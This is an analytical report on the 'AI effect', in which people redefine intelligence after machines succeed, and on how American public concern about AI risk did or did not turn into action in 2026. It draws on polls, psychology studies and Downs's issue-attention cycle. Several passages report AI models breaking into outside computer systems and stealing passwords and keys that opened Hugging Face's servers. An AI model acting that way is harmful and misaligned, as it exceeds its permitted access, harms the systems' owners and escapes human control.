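In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published the same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

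John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, reportedly complained that as soon as a program works, nobody calls it AI anymore. People can stop calling a program AI without changing their minds about intelligence, because a working program usually gets a more specific name, such as "spam filter". Tesler's version is about intelligence itself, and its best-known example is chess.

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

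IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. It searched up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them using rules its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. In February 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but he won the match. In May 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ to 2½.

After Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that chess could be played without deep thinking, much as people can fly without flapping their wings. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had represented thinking in general, but suddenly mattered less in debates about intelligence after Deep Blue's victory.

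McCarthy still saw chess as a way to study intelligence. In 1997 he complained that programmers had built faster and faster players without learning much from them, as if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing.

### Three separate claims

When people cite the AI effect to explain public calm, they combine three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
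|---|---|
| People revise the test | They rate an ability as a weaker sign of intelligence after a machine acquires it |
| People deny that the machine is intelligent | They keep rating AI well below humans as it improves |
| People worry less | Their concern falls because of the revision or the denial, and not for some other reason |

A person can do any one of these without the others. Hofstadter revised his view of chess, but in 2023 he told an interviewer that he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, and that this terrified him and was on his mind almost every day. Kasparov wrote in 1996 that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock, but added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock hadn't made him feel better.

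### What people call essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin came closest to testing the first claim, in five studies with 5,111 participants published in 2023. They became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go, and they noticed that people discussing its victories soon turned to what AI still couldn't do, as if to reassure themselves.

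*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten of them, including using language, using logic and doing computations, and large for the other ten, including having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love.

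In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the attributes that AI seemed to lack as more essential than the other group did.

Further experiments tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The result held up, and telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

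Santoro and Monin had also expected readers of the AI article to lower their ratings of logic, language and the other attributes that AI seemed to share. The readers didn't lower those ratings, but they did rate love and humor more highly. This is a problem for the usual account of the AI effect, in which people decide that an ability was never very special, as Hofstadter did with chess.

The experiments measured what people consider essential to being human, not how intelligent or dangerous they think AI is. Someone could read the article, decide relationships matter more than they had thought, and also conclude that AI is very intelligent and frightening.

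Santoro and Monin's explanation suggests that the change begins with unease. They relied on social identity theory, which holds that people define their group by contrast with other groups. If AI threatens people's sense of being unique, they may put more weight on whatever still sets them apart. That might comfort them, but the experiments don't show whether it did.

Each participant also read about AI only once, in the months before ChatGPT's release. Monin thinks constant news about AI has probably strengthened the effect since then. But in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he and Santoro ask whether people will instead get used to AI's advances and stop feeling any need to rethink what makes them human. Researchers could test this by rerunning the experiment with people who have followed AI news closely and people who haven't.

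### Americans concede more ability than they used to

People's ratings of AI's intelligence have risen slightly overall. If people simply denied that AI was intelligent each time it improved, those ratings should have stayed low.

Americans have become twice as likely since 2022 to consider computers smarter than people, according to YouGov, but those who do may still be a small minority. In March 2025, 13% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people. About a year later, 19% said that some technology was, but that question didn't mention AI, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

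In a July 2026 YouGov survey, 33% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29% said it was worse and 25% said the two were about the same. When respondents compared AI with themselves, more said it was better at thinking than said it was worse. Of the 14 individuals they compared with AI, including themselves, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out ahead.

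Some of these answers say more about the person than about AI. For example, 52% said that AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51% said the same of Joe Biden, and both parties were especially willing to rank AI above their opponents. The comparison by type of reasoning avoids this problem:

| Answering questions that need | AI is better than people | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
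| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

The results depend heavily on how these questions are worded. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) reports that in a YouGov poll for The Economist seven weeks earlier, 43% said AI could not reason better than humans. People who think AI reasons about as well as humans could give that answer too, so the figure doesn't conflict with the 28% who rated AI worse at complex reasoning.

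*Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, by Marken and Nicola, describes a May 2023 Gallup survey in which 5,458 adults compared AI with people at nine tasks. According to Tech.co, 69% thought AI did worse than people at recommending whom to hire, 68% at driving and 62% at giving medical advice. Gallup reports that by 2026 the share had fallen by seven points for driving and five for medical advice but had hardly changed for hiring.

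Most of the people who changed their minds about driving and medical advice now think AI does about as well as people, not better. Helping with homework is the only task where the share of people who say AI outperforms humans has grown since 2023, and it rose only from 26% to 29%. People still rate AI below humans on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

This is a small shift compared with how much AI improved over those three years. Some people may have raised their standard for what counts as doing a task well, which would fit the AI effect. But most people have never ridden in a self-driving car or checked a chatbot's medical advice against a doctor's, so they may be unaware of the improvement rather than denying it.

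YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked in the spring how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. These are the shares who said it is, or will be, better:

| Task | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
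| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |
| Conducting therapy | 10% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 8% | 10% |

The tasks with the lowest ratings depend on humor, morality and relationships, which were among the attributes that Santoro and Monin's participants considered distinctively human. The public seems to have a similar view of what is distinctively human.

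People also expect surprisingly little progress. The figures for translation, software and scientific research are almost the same for today as for ten years from now. Expectations were higher in March 2024, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that 57% expected AI to be better than professional translators within a decade and 44% expected it to be better at creating software. In 2026, those figures were 45% and 37%.

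The fall for translation is about twice the margin of error, but the format had changed, with each person in 2026 rating a random 15 of 22 tasks. If the fall is real, people came to expect less of AI's future abilities while rating its current abilities slightly higher. YouGov had asked about ten of the tasks in an earlier poll. Since then, the share who thought AI was already better had changed by no more than five points on any of them, and had risen from 42% to 47% for translation.

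The polling company Public First also found little change. In one of its surveys, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year before. People who were surprised by a year of progress and kept the same standard should have predicted an earlier date. Perhaps respondents had expected that much progress, hadn't noticed it, or had raised their standard as AI approached it.

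### When a new test is fair

People sometimes have good reason to change a test after a machine passes it, because the result can show that the test was a poor one. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did so but could do nothing except play chess, so winning at chess was no longer evidence of general intelligence.

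*Summits and Goalposts* uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to tell fair revisions of a test from evasive ones. Lakatos compared how scientists respond when their predictions fail. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding small circles to the orbits in their model to explain what they had already seen, but the additions didn't predict anything new. Astronomers who noticed that Uranus was off course proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and an observer then found Neptune there. By this standard, a critic who revises a test should explain what the old one missed and specify in advance what would pass the new one.

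The essay's main example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on AI researcher François Chollet's theory that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The best models scored about 5% on early versions of the test. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, above the human baseline. Chollet and colleagues released a second test in early 2025, which leading models took about a year to master, and a third in March 2026. The third test requires exploring an unfamiliar environment and working out the goal, and leading models at first scored below 1%. The essay describes these changes as fair because the designers specify the ability each new test measures in advance, and the test can show that AI has it.

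Go was a fair replacement for chess by the same standard. After 1997 many people said that Go, with far more possible moves, would require something closer to human intuition. They were right that Deep Blue's method wouldn't work for Go. AlphaGo needed neural networks that learned to judge a position, so people learned something from its victory that they hadn't learned from Deep Blue's.

A test can also reveal a standard that people held without noticing. The essay describes a student who had friends they knew only through text online. When the class asked whether an AI could be such a friend, the student realized they had always assumed these friends would meet them if they were ever in the same town. The student would have been hurt if a human friend had passed through without getting in touch, so they hadn't invented the rule to exclude AI.

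The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, is harder to interpret. Scientific American reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, the news attracted little attention. People may have stopped treating the test as a measure of intelligence because a machine had passed it. But many of them had already been talking to chatbots for two years, so they learned little from a formal pass.

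Most people have never stated a test of intelligence, so Lakatos's standard is hard to apply to them. The standard also doesn't settle whether they should worry. A new ARC-AGI test that AI fails may be an excellent measure of what AI still lacks, but it offers little reassurance about AI systems that can already break into computer networks.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and also proved a broader version of the hypothesis.

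Kit Yates, a mathematician who writes for general readers, conceded AI's ability but wanted to change how mathematicians earn recognition. In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion piece from the day of the announcement, he called for a new way of judging which mathematical questions and answers matter, one that would put humans back at the center. A week later, he wrote that people would look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours."

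Other mathematicians had already asked for more than a correct answer. In July, Alpöge used Claude to disprove another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story," meaning an explanation of why the conjecture was false.

Many mathematicians also complained about the lack of an explanation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-color theorem. This standard is therefore an old one, not one invented to keep AI out, and AI could meet it by producing an explanation.

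Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a mathematician named Deng, who was more open about moving the line between human and AI work. He expects mathematicians to come up with new theories while AI handles technical details, and as AI gets stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details." By Lakatos's standard this is a poor defense of human superiority, since nothing AI did could count against it, but it is more reasonable as a plan for dividing up the work. Mathematicians did much the same when computers took over multiplication and algebra.

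There is much less evidence about the general public. The day after the announcement, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question is about AI's ability, so even a lopsided result could not show whether people now thought less of mathematics or worried more about AI. It is also about the future, although AI had just helped solve such a problem, so some people who answered "no" may not have heard the news.

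Articles for general readers at least show how the public might have heard about the proof. Yates's opinion piece in Live Science was about expertise. Two weeks later, Forshaw (2026) wrote in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the proof raises "difficult questions" for the subject. Someone who read only these two articles might have seen the proof as a problem for mathematicians and had no reason to feel safer or less safe.

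The proof may also have surprised the public less than it surprised mathematicians. Public First had found that people already considered AI best at mathematics. Calculators have outdone people at arithmetic for decades, and someone who has never written a proof may think of one as a long calculation. Santoro and Monin also listed computation and logic among the attributes that AI seemed to share with humans. If so, most people didn't need to redefine intelligence to be unmoved by the proof, because they had never thought of mathematics as something only humans could do well.

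Pollsters could compare new answers with YouGov's spring figures from before the proof, when 26% rated AI better than professional scientists at research and 39% rated it worse. To look for the AI effect itself, they could tell a random half of a sample that AI has proved a famous theorem, then ask everyone how much intelligence it takes to prove that theorem. If the half who were told gave lower answers, they would be doing what Hofstadter did with chess.

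### Denying intelligence doesn't remove the danger

The argument that redefining intelligence makes people calmer rests mostly on a thought experiment in Scientific American. People in the 1990s might have reached for nuclear weapons if they had been shown today's AI, whereas people today keep raising the standard for intelligence and carry on. If people in the 1990s would have been that frightened, something has calmed people since, but gradual familiarity would explain this just as well as a changing definition of intelligence.

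Polls show that people's fear of AI often doesn't match how intelligent they think it is. In YouGov's survey of February and March 2026, 19% of Americans thought some technology was already more intelligent than people, 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The first two groups total 65%, so at least 24% of Americans thought technology already was or would likely become more intelligent than people but weren't concerned that it would end the human race. At least 22% were concerned but didn't think any technology had overtaken people yet.

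These figures show that believing today's AI isn't intelligent is not enough to keep people from worrying. But all of that 22% may have been worried about a more intelligent machine in the future, so the figures don't show that people can fear a machine they will never consider intelligent.

Comparisons between groups suggest that people who rate AI's thinking more highly are less worried, the opposite of what we would expect if denial calmed people. In YouGov's July poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans on all three types of reasoning, and regular users expect less harm from AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better than most of the people in the poll, and they are also more optimistic about its effects. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose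 from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

People who like AI may rate its intelligence highly because they like it, so these comparisons can't show what would happen if someone changed their mind about how intelligent it is. The comparisons are still evidence against the idea that the public is calm because it thinks AI is stupid.

People can also worry about AI because they doubt its ability. Someone who thinks AI is worse than people at choosing whom to hire has good reason to object when employers use it for that. Hearing that a chatbot only matches patterns might reassure someone who fears it is plotting but alarm someone whose doctor relies on it.

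People can also remain unimpressed without becoming less concerned. In both March 2025 and the spring of 2026, 47% of Americans told YouGov that AI's advances made them feel concerned, and 54% said cautious. Only 23% said they were impressed in 2025, and 21% in 2026.

An Android Central columnist described a poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. He responded that "machinery is not intelligent" and that only the people who program it do any thinking. Even if he is right, his claim is about what to call the machine, and people could accept it without changing their answers to either question. For example, the passwords and keys that OpenAI's models stole in July opened Hugging Face's servers regardless of whether the models were intelligent.

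## Whether concern becomes attention, precaution and political action

Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may not think about it again until asked. That worry can affect how AI develops only if people keep the subject in mind, take precautions or press politicians to act. In autumn 2026, a warning about AI reached far more people than similar warnings had before, which gave a chance to see whether they would do so.

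### How attention to a problem rises and falls

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many social problems goes through five stages. He called this the issue-attention cycle:

1. The problem exists and may already be serious. Experts and campaigners worry about it, but most people pay little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public. People also feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
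3. People realize that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it had before the alarm. Organizations that governments created in the meantime keep working on it.

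Of the three reactions in the fourth stage, only boredom resembles habituation, while discouragement is closer to giving up. A drop in headlines about AI therefore wouldn't show that the public had stopped worrying.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it seriously harmed only a minority, if its causes benefited the majority or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since most people haven't suffered serious harm from it and many find it useful. It may not meet the third, because AI keeps producing new events. Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than usual, partly because people could see smog and could blame a small group of polluters. AI companies are as easy to blame, but what a model does inside a company's computers is much harder to see than smog.

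For AI, the cycle predicts that attention will fall after the alarm of 2026 but stay above its earlier level. Downs gave no timetable, which makes the prediction hard to refute. If attention is still high after a year, a supporter of the theory can say that the decline hasn't started yet.

### The alarm of September 2026

From July to September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had broken into outside computer systems. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of two earlier resignations:

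| Date | Who resigned | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | About 1 million in two days |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

The third figure was at least 16 times as high as either of the first two, which alone would suggest that people were tiring of such warnings. The message had hardly changed. As Lichtenberg points out, more senior people had said much the same, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

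However, the same user can view a post several times, many users live outside the United States, and X's software influences how far a post spreads. The view count shows that the warning circulated widely, but not how many people believed it or remembered it a week later.

Coxon had several advantages over Leike and Sharma. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. The summer's break-ins had also given people recent examples of AI systems getting out of control.

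Lichtenberg gives most weight to the backlash against the data centers that run AI. When Hinton left Google, data centers weren't yet a political issue. Three organizations that track opinion on them found that it shifted from a three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September many Americans already had a grievance against AI companies, and Coxon gave them another. This explanation fits the timing, but so do the break-ins and the support from Coxon's colleagues, and one surge isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

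Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and something as trivial as the time of day someone posts may set it off.

In an availability cascade, people who weren't worried become worried, so anonymous polls should show more worry. The preference cascade that Mowshowitz described should hardly change those polls, because the people in it are voicing a worry they already had.

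### What the polls recorded

Several pollsters interviewed Americans in the weeks after Coxon resigned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* came out on September 18. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed later that month. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll whose interviews ended on September 28. Roser reports an October poll that Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post.

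| Poll | Interviews | Result | Comparable earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | By September 18 | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | None known |
| YouGov | September 18–21 | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | Yes, since YouGov describes concerns as rising |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | None known |
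| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27 | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% in March |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | None known from AP-NORC |
| Ipsos, in Roser | October 9–13 | 17% call AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good | None known |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life gives the clearest comparison between the months before the alarm and the weeks after it. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good fell by two points. The margin of error for a change between two polls of this size is about four points, even before allowing for weighting, so a rise of more than about two points is unlikely. The summer's break-ins and the September warnings therefore had little or no net effect on how Americans expected AI to affect their own lives. But someone could become much more afraid of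 a catastrophe without changing their view of whether AI helps or harms them day to day.

The 73% figure is closer to the subject of the warnings, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. Ten months earlier, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that concern about losing control of AI was steady at about 60% in various polls. In early 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac asked a milder question, whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival," and many people who think extinction unlikely might still say they are somewhat concerned about that. Only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were very concerned. Concern may have risen in September, but these figures can't establish that it did.

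The AP-NORC result also has no direct predecessor, but YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in May 2026, before the alarm. The two pollsters got almost the same result for Democrats (77% in May and 76% in September) but not for Republicans (68% and 54%). If AP-NORC's methods simply produced lower figures, the Democratic figure should have been lower too. Republicans may instead have followed President Trump, who opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). However, the pollsters may have differed in how they classified people who lean toward a party, which could also explain the Republican gap.

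The best evidence that concern rose comes from YouGov, which found increases in both the United States and Britain. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. A rise in both countries would be hard to explain by American party politics alone. But the American rise may not have been broad, since liberals account for the increase in concern on YouGov's long-running question about human extinction.

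Americans agreed more about what to do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that people wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

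This doesn't quite match the second stage of Downs's cycle, because people were alarmed but had little confidence in those who would have to act. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. People who never expected a solution can't be disappointed when one proves difficult, but they may give up sooner.

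The 86% also may not have considered what they would have to give up for safety standards. The question mentioned slower development, which sounds like a burden on companies. Support might fall if pollsters mentioned higher prices or a longer wait for new medicines. The third stage of the cycle begins when people notice sacrifices of that kind.

The last of these interviews took place on October 13, about five weeks after Coxon resigned. Pollsters don't appear to have repeated the questions in November or December, so nobody can yet say whether the concern lasted.

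### Whether AI became a priority

Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem is a stricter test. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer about computers or technology in six of the first seven months of 2026, and 1% did in April. The figure was 1% again in September, so the alarm had produced no visible surge in such answers.

However, Gallup may have collected the September figure slightly too early. In four of the previous five years, it finished its September interviews between the 15th and the 17th. If it did the same in 2026, it interviewed many people before they could have heard of Coxon.

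AI looks more important when pollsters include it in a list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, in which people could name several issues as among the most important to their vote:

| Issue | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| The cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
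| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

These five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three issues. For many of the 35%, AI was probably one concern on a long list. Still, about a third of adults connected AI with their vote, far more than one would expect from the Gallup question. AP-NORC doesn't appear to have included AI in such a list before, so the figure may be a large rise or no rise at all.

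When voters picked a single issue on election day, November 3, most chose something other than AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Some who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs they expect AI to eliminate, but most also expressed concern about gas and grocery prices.

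Other problems competed with AI for public attention throughout the alarm. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) covers interviews from October 2 to 5, less than a month after Coxon resigned. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked at the top in Gallup's October survey of registered voters. AI's low salience could reflect these competing concerns, so it isn't good evidence of habituation.

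AI risks had low salience earlier, too. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several widely reported warnings, including the 2023 call for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

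Search figures for September 2026 and the following months would be a useful test of Downs's cycle, since people search without a pollster prompting them. Researchers would need to separate searches about Coxon from searches about AI safety, because curiosity about one person usually passes quickly. If safety searches settled at two or three times their level before July, that would fit the last stage of the cycle. A full return to the old level would suggest that the alarm had been mostly an online event.

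### Votes against data centers

The clearest political action came in local votes on data centers. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures, decided by voters in 10 states on November 3, that would restrict construction in various ways. Voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Some of these voters had to campaign to get a measure on the ballot.

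Fear of what AI might do seems to have been a minor reason for opposing data centers. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that opponents mentioned utility bills, water use and air pollution. Polls show similar worries. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg mentions, 77% were worried about higher electricity rates and 64% said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing.

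The timing also suggests that the alarm didn't cause the opposition. Lichtenberg reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, months before the companies disclosed any break-ins. By the time Coxon resigned, Gallup and YouGov had each found that at least 71% of respondents opposed a data center in their own area. In Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, the figure was 72%, according to EconoTimes. These figures come from different pollsters, but they don't suggest a jump. Annenberg also interviewed the same people in the winter and summer, and found that opposition to local data centers rose while opinion of AI's effect on the country stayed level.

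Opposing a data center may still give people a way to act on a more general dislike of AI. Nobody can vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model, but a town can refuse a building permit. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac who worked on its AI polls, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address," EconoTimes reports. Someone worried about jobs or extinction might vote against a data center for that reason but talk about the water supply because they expect it to persuade more of their neighbors.

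Researchers could measure this motive with a survey experiment. They would describe the same building, with the same demand for power and water, to all participants, but tell half that it would run AI and the other half that it would store bank records. Any extra opposition to the AI version would reflect what people think of AI itself. Without such a comparison, the ballot measures show that people will act against the local burdens of AI, but not how many of them also wanted to make AI safer.

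Most people also don't treat data centers as a priority, even if they oppose them. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. But a motivated 30% can win a local vote with low turnout, and the groups they form may continue after the alarm fades, as Downs would expect. Their aims may not suit people who fear advanced AI, since a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another.

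### Why worried people keep using AI

Americans' use of AI has kept growing even as they say that it worries them. People can have good reasons to use a technology they fear, so growing use doesn't necessarily mean that they have become habituated. It could be a sign of habituation if people who have grown comfortable with chatbots express concern only when a pollster asks.

Using a chatbot benefits the user immediately, while giving it up does almost nothing to reduce the danger. If one person stops using ChatGPT because they are afraid of human extinction, OpenAI will train its next model anyway. The same person can sensibly support a law that slows all the companies down, just as someone can drive to work and vote for stricter pollution limits. Some people have little choice, because their employer requires AI or they compete with colleagues who use it.

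Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Fortune that he expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, and mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch is still worried, so he hasn't become habituated. But he may have given up on influencing the outcome, which could make him as unlikely to act as someone who has stopped worrying.

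YouGov's polls from 2025 give some evidence that regular users can become more worried. In March, 17% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a negative effect on society. By June, the figure was 27%. The group had grown only slightly, from about 30% of the public to 32%. Even if every added user had expected a negative effect, the figure would have risen to only about 22%. Either many existing users became more pessimistic, or many stopped using AI and more pessimistic people took their place. If using AI made people less worried, the effect was too weak to prevent this rise.

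Heavy AI users can also be politically active. Trippenbach and colleagues divided respondents to the five-country survey into 20 groups based on their answers to 15 questions. Members of one group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites," use AI heavily and are more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children, but they are also acutely worried about its risks and protest more often than most people. The researchers singled out this group partly because it was worried and active, so it shows that use, trust, worry and action can occur in the same people, but not that heavy users are usually like this.

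A worried person may also take precautions while continuing to use AI, for example by avoiding it for important decisions. Labow reports that in September, 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Some of the others may have avoided it because they didn't trust AI with their vote, but many probably didn't need help. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people why they avoid particular uses.

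Researchers could also ask regular users whether they could stop using AI without losing money or time, and whether they check its answers more or less often than a year ago. If people who are free to stop keep using AI, check it less and feel less worried, while still rating the danger as high as before, habituation would be a good explanation. If worry is greatest among people who can't stop, their jobs explain the growth in use better than their feelings about AI do.

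### Which warnings move people to act

In October 2025, 11 months before Coxon's resignation, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and showed them online to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

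This method, known as maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages because they might call nearly all of them important if they rated each one separately. Each person saw each message about three times (60 displays divided by 18 messages), usually beside different alternatives, so the researchers could work out how compelling each one was relative to the rest. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

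Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which did well whatever their wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and human extinction as least compelling, and extinction did worst. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

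With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower a theme's score. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. The results for extinction were more consistent across groups, but three other messages about extinction might have done better.

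The scores also only compare the themes with one another. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything, so the scores don't show how many people each theme would motivate to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore hold people's attention without leading them to act.

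Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. All three would apply the first time someone heard such a warning, so if they are right, repetition doesn't explain the public's weak response to extinction warnings since 2023.

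They expected bold warnings to attract attention at first and then be dismissed, and they were trying to predict action, so more than 100 million views of a post about AI companies gambling with people's lives do not necessarily refute them. Most of what is known about the autumn is compatible with their expectation. Concern about survival was widespread, but few people named AI as the country's main problem, and those who voted on an AI-related measure talked mostly about bills, water and pollution.

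They also discuss an awkward case for their argument, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced both public opinion and policy. They answer that nuclear war wasn't an abstract danger to its audience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

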